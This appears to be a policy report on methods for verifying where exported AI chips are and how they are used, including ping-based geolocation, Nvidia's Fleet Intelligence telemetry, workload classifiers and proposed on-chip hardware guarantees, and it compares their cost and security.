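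These results are encouraging, but nobody in the tests was trying to cheat. The timed replies also came from the server's network connection and were not signed by the chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately, by measuring tiny differences in how fast its parts reach memory, a pattern they argue another chip could not imitate. The signed exchange uses one reply for both timing and identification. Here they were separate measurements, so the fast reply shows where the server's connection was, and only indirectly where the chip was.

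### Satellite positioning and network addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal timing, and GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres. But the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so officials have to trust a device that the owner controls. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and cheap equipment can imitate them. Brass and Aarne describe how University of Texas researchers used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. GPS signals also have trouble getting through data centre walls, and AI chips have no antenna to receive them.

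Some newer satellite signals, including those of Europe's Galileo system, carry a form of authentication. The implementation plan suggests using them at data centres near a border, where signal timing is least precise. The owner would have to cooperate by installing an antenna.

A network address is even easier to obtain than a satellite position. Internet companies record which provider and region each address belongs to, and websites use these records to estimate where their visitors are. But an owner can route traffic through a machine in another country, so that only that machine's address is visible. Phone networks can locate a handset from nearby masts, often to within 500 metres, but locating a chip this way would also require an antenna, and attackers have long abused the systems involved.

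Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed these options in 2026. According to Tavenner, they concluded that signal timing is secure enough, despite "serious limitations", but that satellite and network-based methods are not. Those weaker methods can still support a timing result, as the network records did in Sofia, and can provide leads when a careless smuggler does not hide an address in Shenzhen.

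### Keys and firmware

The signed exchange is reliable only if the key exists nowhere but on the chip. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute as saying that Nvidia puts the key on the silicon itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker with specialised laboratory tools might extract the key, and another machine at the declared site could then answer in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

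Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do this 10,000 times. A flaw in the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) could be worse, because it might expose every chip of the same model. Manufacturers can fix such flaws with an update if owners can't reinstall the old version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, and new chips may be necessary.

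Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a key, by measuring the manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter and records the order of their updates. The manufacturer would record each chip's results before sale. A landmark would later send a new random starting value and compare the chip's response with the record.

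Tee and Happel tested the fingerprinting program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times on each chip with each of two starting values. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. That is a good result for 24 chips, but a worldwide system would have to tell millions apart. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

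Timing is also a problem because each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a signature probably takes less than a millisecond, according to the LessWrong post. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, a slow run would be indistinguishable at the landmark from an extra 2,900 km of distance, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Fingerprints may therefore be more useful for confirming which chip is present, for example during an inspection, than for measuring how far away it is.

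The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. Officials can reduce this risk by keeping landmarks out of the restricted countries and using a method that tolerates a few false reports.

### Chips that do not answer

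A chip can reply only when it is installed, powered on and connected to a network. IAPS notes that the method therefore provides little information during shipping and storage, when much diversion happens. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted, for example, might never have replied to a landmark.

A chip's failure to respond can still warn officials of a problem if they know which chips should respond. If a registry lists 10,000 chips at a data centre and 9,700 of them respond, officials can ask the owner about the other 300 by serial number, whereas without a registry they would not know that those 300 existed.

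The deadline for a chip's first reply is harder to set. New chips can sit idle for weeks or months, so many honest buyers would miss a 30-day deadline because their buildings weren't ready. A six-month deadline would spare them, but a smuggler would also have six months before a reply was due. Officials could set a short deadline and accept a photograph or a video inspection from anyone who misses it.

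Older chips need inspections instead, as do data centres with no outside connection, if the manufacturer can't update the chips or the owner refuses the update. Most chips already in China would presumably not reply, and a missing reply doesn't show which country a chip is in.

### Borders close to a landmark

A chip has to reply faster to rule out a restricted country that is closer to the landmark. The LessWrong post gives the example of a landmark in Seoul, about 38 km from North Korea. To rule out North Korea, a reply would have to arrive within 0.38 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre, or 0.25 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signing the reply could take longer than that by itself, so even a chip in the same room as the landmark might fail. Round trips between two data-centre regions within South Korea typically took 10 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance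 of 1,000 km in fibre or 1,500 km in a vacuum, and a circle of either radius includes parts of China.

North Korea is an unlikely destination for large numbers of AI chips. China is about 390 km from Seoul across the Yellow Sea, which allows 3.9 milliseconds for a round trip in fibre. A landmark in the same city as the chip could probably get a reply within that time, but one at the other end of the country could not. The implementation plan also names Taiwan as a place that needs many landmarks. Brass and Aarne add the Polish city of Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

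It is easier to rule out China for chips in Singapore and Malaysia, the countries that appear most often in smuggling cases. Their main data-centre areas are around 2,000 km or more from Hainan by the shortest routes, so even a mediocre connection to a local landmark should be fast enough. The method may therefore work well on the route that matters most to American officials. It would be much less useful for showing which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in, since a 3-millisecond reply to Singapore could come from Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

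### The dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. In July 2025, industry groups asked lawmakers to hold a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review" first, according to Transformer. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

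Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

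Nvidia's public record supports Foster's account, which alone would be weak evidence because it is one side's memory of a private conversation and Foster wants the bill to pass. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia then developed it, and in December 2026 Huang told senators that the company had deployed its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. Since Nvidia sells this tool, it would be hard for the company to maintain that the basic technique is infeasible.

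The trade association's word "untested" is easier to defend, if it means untested against people trying to cheat. Nvidia's tool works for customers who choose to install it, and Alpay and Alpay measured machines whose operators had no reason to interfere. Nvidia has confirmed that its software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. The word "new" is accurate for AI chips, although researchers have used signal delay to locate other machines on the internet since the early 2000s.

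"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three claims, because companies would not have to use signal timing where it doesn't work. The bill asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, as IAPS points out, and would also accept inspections.

Manufacturers might still struggle to meet the bill's 180-day deadline. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months, while critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years for ping-based tracking and calls its precision relatively low. These estimates probably differ because they assume different opponents. Manufacturers need only new software and a network of landmarks if the keys in today's chips are secure enough to deter an ordinary smuggler, but they may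 need new chips if the system has to withstand a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a risk* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and, like CSIS, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The feasibility argument is harder to defend for signal timing, which needs only a few hundred landmarks and a brief exchange with each chip. The argument about users is correct, but it is an objection only to relying on location alone.

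A public trial could settle much of the dispute. Nvidia or BIS could enrol 10,000 chips in several countries and have an independent team secretly move 100 of them or try to disguise their locations. The results would show how many of the 100 the system detected, how many of the other 9,900 it wrongly flagged, and how long each false alarm took to resolve.

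## Telemetry on how chips are used

Telemetry from a chip or its server could show some of what the chip is doing, whereas inspections and signal timing can show only where it is. Data-centre operators already collect telemetry to find faults and save electricity. In November 2026, Nvidia began presenting its own telemetry service, Fleet Intelligence, as a tool against smuggling.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

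The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data about the server and its GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists this data, some of which describes the machine, including each GPU's model, serial number and firmware version, and the server's public and private network addresses. The agent also continually sends readings such as temperature, errors, power draw, how busy each GPU's processors and memory are, and how much data the GPU exchanges with other chips.

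Most of these items are for ordinary maintenance. Nvidia collects serial numbers for warranty claims and inventories, for example, and energy totals so that a cloud company can see which customers use the most power. But the operator of a chip registry could also match the serial numbers to declared owners. The list does not include the customer's files, programs or AI models, or the name of whoever is renting the server.

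The data-centre operator sees the readings on a dashboard. Nvidia also receives them because it hosts the service, and it collects anonymous fault data from all users. Officials see less than either. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that customers would give BIS a report when audited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not say in its announcement whether BIS will receive data at other times.

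### How it checks identity and location

Fleet Intelligence checks identity by attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself or its software:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using credentials stored on the chip.
3. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
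4. The operator sees a pass or a fail on the dashboard.

The check runs daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unmodified firmware responded, but it does not show how busy the chip has been, because usage readings come from ordinary software on a server the operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that an operator can falsify such readings or replay old ones.

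Only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips support attestation. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, support the monitoring but not attestation. This is a serious gap because the Super Micro indictment covers both models, and the H200 is the chip BIS now considers licensing for China.

Operators assign their own servers to "compute zones", according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, so a zone records only the location the operator declares, like the address in a registry. Signal timing provides independent evidence of location. The service combines it with other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

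### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an "opt-in" tool for keeping GPUs healthy and did not mention smuggling. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried an early version. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, dates Nvidia's post promoting the service to May 2026. By then any owner, operator or cloud customer of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs could use it for free.

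On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as describing the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

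Nvidia can enforce the requirement by withholding chips. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that customers who had already passed background checks would face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gives no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. It also covers only neoclouds. That would include a company like Megaspeed, but the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have been covered. Huang told senators in written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

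### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It does not say how many are in use in total, so the best available comparison is Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of over 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If the covered GPUs are all H100s and H200s, they amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7% of that total. Epoch AI's Megaspeed figures imply that each Blackwell equals about 2.2 H100s, so if the covered GPUs are mostly Blackwells, they amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5%.

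A fair estimate of the share is therefore roughly 1%. The world's stock has grown since January, which makes the true share smaller. But the 15 million also includes other companies' chips, so the share of Nvidia's own GPUs is larger. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia runs "hundreds of thousands" in its own cloud.

The covered chips are not a random sample either. Nearly all their operators presumably joined while the tool was optional, and a company that was diverting chips had no reason to volunteer. Even if all 100,000 of those GPUs are where they should be, that is weak evidence about where other chips are.

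### What the readings can reveal

Nvidia built these readings to help operators with maintenance, but several of them also provide clues about what a chip is doing:

| Reading | What it measures | Clue about use |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core activity | How often the circuits for matrix multiplication are working | AI work relies on them heavily |
| Number format | Whether the chip calculates with 64-bit, 16-bit or other numbers | 64-bit work suggests scientific simulation |
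| Memory traffic | How busy the link to the chip's memory is | Writing text with a finished model often strains memory more than arithmetic |
| Chip-to-chip traffic | Data exchanged with other GPUs | Training a large model requires regular, heavy exchanges |
| Power | Current draw and total energy | Training draws high power for long periods |

An analyst would need to combine several signals to infer how chips are being used. If 5,000 GPUs start work within the same minute, draw nearly constant power for 40 days and pause together to save their progress, they are almost certainly training one model. If their power use rises every morning and falls every night, they are more likely to be processing user requests. Scientific simulations can also run at high power for weeks, so power use alone could not distinguish them from training.

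The hardware for more direct measurement already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and cites a RAND finding that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, chip-to-chip traffic and power. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so their readings are useful but become weak evidence if the operator is dishonest.

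### From chips to training operations

Laws that single out large AI models usually do so by the number of operations in the training run. An official who knows the hardware can estimate it:

**total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Take 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds:

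**10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations**

That is just above 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. It is about a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order.

A registry could supply the number of chips and their model, and rental records could supply the number of days. Utilisation is harder to learn, and here it determines whether the run crosses the threshold. The total is 7.8 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%, and it crosses the threshold at about 39%.

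Nvidia's counter for tensor-core activity records the share of time in which any tensor core is working, even if most are idle, so it gives an upper limit on utilisation. A genuine reading of 35% would show that the run stayed below 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but a reading of 60% would be inconclusive. Officials would also need to know the number format, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

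The formula's total also includes any work the chips did besides training. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips were answering users' questions, the training run used only 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stayed under the threshold.

Cloud companies can make a rougher estimate from chip-hours, without readings from the chips. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that each provider keep a running total of every customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A provider might, for example, question a customer who reaches 3.5 million H100-hours.

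An electricity meter offers a check that doesn't depend on the operator's software. The servers for 10,000 H100s would use about 300,000 kilowatt-hours a day at the rate Sastry and colleagues calculated for Amazon's supercomputer. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but uses twice the expected electricity month after month, inspectors have good reason to look for undeclared machines.

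### Telling training from other work

Researchers have built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They drew on power, network traffic, processor use and memory traffic. This result applies when cloud companies cooperate, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. As of April 2026, when Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested these methods against deliberate disguise.

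Later work has begun to fill that gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assembled records of 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, plus 40 jobs that ran finished models and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Its method uses readings that don't slow the chip down. Another method, WAVE, identifies finished models as they run with 87–93% accuracy, but its 24 detailed counters add 1,200–5,300% to the running time. Even at the lower figure, a one-hour job would take 13 hours, so WAVE could suit occasional spot checks but not routine monitoring.

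*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses a classifier to identify a chip's work from the current that powers it, without relying on the chip's own readings. A Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in the current through a cable, made 930 five-second recordings of one H200 at 10 million measurements a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The classifier separated training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that had not been among its examples. Training was recognizable mainly by the step that updates the model.

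The experimenters then tried four ways of disguising training as running a finished model, and made 680 more recordings. They prepared an improved detector with examples of other disguises but not the one being tested. It caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises, but did worse against the fourth. The first three results are strong because a real inspector wouldn't know which disguise to expect, but an evader needs only one disguise that works.

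Inspectors would have to enter the data centre to fit such probes. The cost might be manageable, because most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. A sensor taking 40,000 measurements a second could in principle capture it, with 1/250 as much data as the laboratory equipment produced.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose that 5% of the jobs in a data centre are training and that a detector misclassifies 3% of training jobs and 3% of other jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would catch about 48 of the 50 training runs but also flag about 29 of the others, so more than a third of its alerts would be wrong. Watching each job for longer would remove some random errors, but it wouldn't help with a harmless program that resembles training every time it runs.

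Two other approaches rely less on a classifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses an H200's supply current, but to check whether the chip is running the job its operator declared. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that both the server and the chip may be untrustworthy, and tests whether small measurement programs can detect activity from the outside. A chip that is secretly busy may take longer to finish a set task, or have less memory free for it. Either sign could show that a supposedly idle chip is working, though not necessarily what it is working on.

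Governments have more resources for deception than cloud customers do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying workloads from their power use would be difficult against a determined state, but more feasible if developers temporarily let inspectors see their code, which would supply correctly labelled examples. It also suggests that inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but restrict the group's connection to the rest of the data centre. That connection would carry enough data for written answers, but too little for the updates that chips must exchange to train a large model together. On their own, 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

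### Meters, snapshots and added processors

More ambitious proposals would build the monitoring into hardware that the owner cannot easily alter.

The simplest form of telemetry is a meter that counts the chip's operations. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the owner needs a new licence. Ten thousand such blocks would take up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The large number of blocks provides redundancy, but no single barrier protects them all from physical attack.

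A meter would replace the uncertain utilisation figure with a count of the operations a chip performs. It wouldn't show what the operations were for, since a chip can perform the same number while training a model or answering questions.

Shavit's 2023 scheme deals with purpose by having chips save evidence of the models they worked on:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and stores a hash of them.
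2. The developer keeps records of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at various stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer which run each one came from.
4. They repeat short stretches of that run, starting from one set of saved weights and confirming that the recorded data and settings lead to the next.

A hash lets inspectors check that the developer has produced the right weights, but doesn't itself reveal them. If the developer can't account for a hash, the chip has run something undeclared. As with on-site inspections, a small random sample of chips would probably expose a secret run that had left evidence on a tenth of them.

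Repeating the training is the hardest step. GPUs don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without letting a false record pass. They would also need a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the developer's model, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

The same study describes how such checks could support "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 allow at most 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed with 16-bit numbers. That is about a ninth of the European threshold, so the unverified hours from ten such months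 would be enough to exceed it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", to monitor the AI chip. In this design, known as FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and the AI chip's memory. The guarantee processor could check what the AI chip is doing, sign the result and encrypt it so that only the intended recipient can read it. For example, it could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. Guarantee processors in different machines could also communicate securely, which matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips and inspectors need one total for all of them.

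*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the guarantee processor would need, including a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and its own protection in case someone got through the enclosure. Some versions would destroy the chip if they detected tampering. Putting the security in one place makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

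| Tool | Stage | What officials would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Product | Software on the operator's server |
| Classification from supply current | Laboratory experiments | The sensor and whoever fitted it |
| Limits on connections between chips | Design based on existing technology | Inspectors' control of the cabling |
| On-chip meter | Design | The chip's resistance to tampering |
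| Shavit's snapshots | Design | The chip's firmware and a neutral data centre |
| FlexHEG | Design | The enclosure and the guarantee processor |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. One version of FlexHEG might be faster, because engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The tools that a treaty would most need are therefore the furthest from use. They also depend on a few companies continuing to dominate chip production, and Ansari thinks that dominance is coming to an end.

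### Remote customers

A chip's telemetry, like its location, does not show who is renting it. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix).

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia rents 2,000 GPUs to a Chinese AI company. Each chip is where it should be and passes attestation, and the readings show that it is busy and perhaps that it is training a model. The readings would be identical if a Malaysian university were doing the same work, but the November 2026 rule on remote access may require a licence for the Chinese company and not for the university.

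An auditor can use the neocloud's billing records to tell the two apart, and Ansari rates such records as usable now. Identity checks modelled on those in banking would add the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. If the neocloud also records the serial numbers of the chips it assigned to each customer, an auditor can combine the records with telemetry to estimate how much computation each customer performed.

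Customer records also have gaps. A developer could rent 2,000 chips from each of five providers instead of 10,000 from one. In the earlier example, each provider would see about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold, and only someone with all five sets of records could add them up. Training across several sites is slower and harder, but developers are getting better at it. A provider may also know only its immediate customer, which could be a front company or another cloud company that rents the chips out again. An organisation that uses its own chips has no rental records.

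Nvidia may be able to combine some of these records. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, before receiving any GPUs, neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Comparing the lists might show that one developer is a customer of several providers. But the lists describe customers at the time of purchase, and a neocloud can sign new ones later. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it.

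### Trade secrets and backdoors

Developers have good reason to treat telemetry as confidential. Even coarse readings would reveal when a company started a large training run, how many chips it used and how often the run failed, and detailed measurements could reveal more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Measurements that let an inspector recognise training might therefore also expose the model's design.

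One remedy is to share less. A cloud company could report only that a customer had passed a threshold and keep the underlying readings to itself. A sensor could send its conclusion and delete the recording. These measures protect secrets, but they make it harder for officials to check whether the conclusion is right. FlexHEG is meant to avoid this trade-off by having hardware that both sides trust perform the check, but such hardware is not yet on the market.

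China has raised a different objection. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, its weaker chip for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. It repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring service that December, saying its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

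The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor when it issued the summons, and Fleet Intelligence doesn't match the accusation well. Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, so it is not designed to change settings or shut a chip down. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, and customers can inspect a sample of the output before sending anything. This addresses the fear of a hidden function in the agent well, but customers still can't see what happens to their data on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia also used to tell critics that the service was optional, which will no longer be true for neoclouds outside the United States.

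Any monitoring system also gives attackers a new target. A flaw in the agent could let them into every server that runs it, and a central database of serial numbers, network addresses and activity would be valuable to spies and thieves. Operators can limit the first risk by giving the agent few privileges, and Nvidia can limit the second by storing less data.

The danger is greater for hardware that can stop a chip. If a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, anyone who stole the key for issuing licences, or blocked their delivery, might disable thousands of chips at once. Hospitals, banks and armed forces that rely on AI would have reason to object in any country. Governments that want only to monitor chips could avoid this risk by leaving out the ability to stop them.

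Even perfectly secure telemetry would not satisfy China while the readings go to an American company that must obey American law. Engineering the agent better can't resolve this, because the dispute is about who receives the data. A treaty could keep the readings in the data centre for inspectors from both sides to examine, or send them to an international body. Under export controls, the United States sets the terms alone, and a Chinese buyer's only protection is to refuse the chip.

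## Studies that compare the tools

Registries, inspections, signal timing and telemetry all have gaps, so governments will probably need several of them and must decide which to pay for first. Researchers have begun to compare the tools, but they don't always agree on which ones are ready. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they want a tool to do and whom they expect it to catch.

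### Georgetown's test of location methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assess ways to find out where an exported chip is. Feldgoise described the results in an interview with Tavenner. The study covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
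- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network-based methods and ping-based verification.

The four criteria were, roughly, that officials can check the result (verifiability), the method locates the chip precisely enough (accuracy), a dishonest owner can't easily falsify the result (security), and officials can repeat the check later (repeatability). Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

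One likely reason is that, in the methods that failed, the owner controls most of the equipment that produces the evidence, such as the camera in a video inspection or the receiver in satellite positioning.

Even the methods that passed have limits. Voltgrid News cites a report that CSET estimates pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. That accuracy would require a landmark very close to the chip, since light in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond. Confirming that a chip in Malaysia is not in China requires far less precision.

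CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. A method with weak security would therefore fail even if it were cheap.

### Detected chips per dollar

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed, inspections and signal timing, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario.

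Each of the ten million scenarios is a different combination of assumptions, not a separate observation. The result therefore shows that signal timing does better than the alternatives, or at least as well, across all the values the researchers tried. It can't show what would happen outside those ranges, or correct for anything the model leaves out.

A rough calculation using other researchers' figures, not CSET's inputs, shows how signal timing could have such a large advantage. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is at most about $333,000 a year if spread over three years. Grunewald's inspection programme would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips.

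Suppose that smugglers divert 20,000 of a million exported chips and that inspectors detect 95% of them, or 19,000:

**inspections: 19,000 ÷ $2.5 million = 7.6 chips per $1,000**

**signal timing, to match that: 7.6 × 333 ≈ 2,500 chips**

Signal timing would therefore have to detect only about an eighth of the diverted chips to match inspections per dollar. Its advantage would grow with the number of chips, because checking five million would require about five times as many inspection visits but no additional landmarks.

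Several assumptions could change this result:

- **The cost of the landmarks.** The 2024 estimate assumed several dozen of them, but later estimates run from 100 to 500. If the system cost ten times as much, or $3.3 million a year, inspections would be cheaper for a million chips. For five million chips, inspections would cost $12.5 million, and signal timing would be cheaper again.
- **False alarms.** If 100 data centres a year failed the check for innocent reasons and each needed a $3,000 visit, the annual cost of signal timing would rise from $333,000 to $633,000. It would then have to detect about a quarter of the diverted chips to match inspections.
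- **Chips that never reply.** If silence doesn't count as detection, signal timing could miss most diverted chips.
- **Security.** If owners found a way to falsify replies for a whole chip model, detection could collapse for millions of chips at once.

How the model treats chips that don't reply matters most for cases like Super Micro's, where the servers might never have replied to a landmark. Signal timing would look very good in such a case if the model counted missing replies as detections, and almost useless if it ignored them.

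The number of chips detected per dollar also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. A failed ping suggests that a chip may be in the wrong place. An inspector who visits the site can find empty racks, collect invoices and ask the staff where the servers went. Feldgoise and his colleagues therefore want physical inspections to supplement signal timing, especially for "follow-on enforcement". Officials would use signal timing, which is cheap, to choose where to send inspectors.

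Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on getting around them. The extra cost might deter some smuggling, but he thought nobody could know exactly how much. The simulation compares detected chips, so it doesn't measure deterrence. Feldgoise said BIS aims to find and break up large smuggling rings because preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

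### What BIS could use within a year

A 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists methods that BIS could put into use in about a year. It covers who uses a chip and what for, as well as where it is.

| Question | Method | Main limit, according to IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On-site inspection | Expensive and labour-intensive |
| Location | Video inspection | Easier to stage than a visit |
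| Location | Signal timing | Little information during shipping and storage |
| User | Enhanced customer checks | Works before the sale but not as continuing monitoring |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with business records | Can only show whether the declaration is plausible |

For the customer checks, exporters would use specialised software to search company filings and other public records for links to restricted organisations. Suppose a new company in Malaysia orders 3,000 GPUs, and one of its directors also runs a Chinese firm on BIS's Entity List, which names organisations subject to special licence requirements. The software could find the connection before the chips ship. It would not detect whether the Malaysian company found a new customer a year later.

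The check on use also relies on public records. An exporter has good reason to question a furniture importer that orders 3,000 GPUs to develop medicines. But renting out GPUs is a neocloud's normal business, so almost any declared use would be consistent with its records. The check is therefore weakest for neoclouds, whose customers are also the hardest to identify. IAPS suggests that cloud companies could run similar checks on their own customers if export rules covered cloud access.

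IAPS and CSET both endorse on-site inspections and signal timing. CSET rejects video on security grounds, but IAPS includes it because a tool that smugglers can sometimes evade may still make smuggling more expensive. Whether video is suitable depends on how officials would use it. It would be a poor basis for certifying that a chip has not moved, but a reasonable first step when a chip fails to reply and an inspector cannot arrive for a week.

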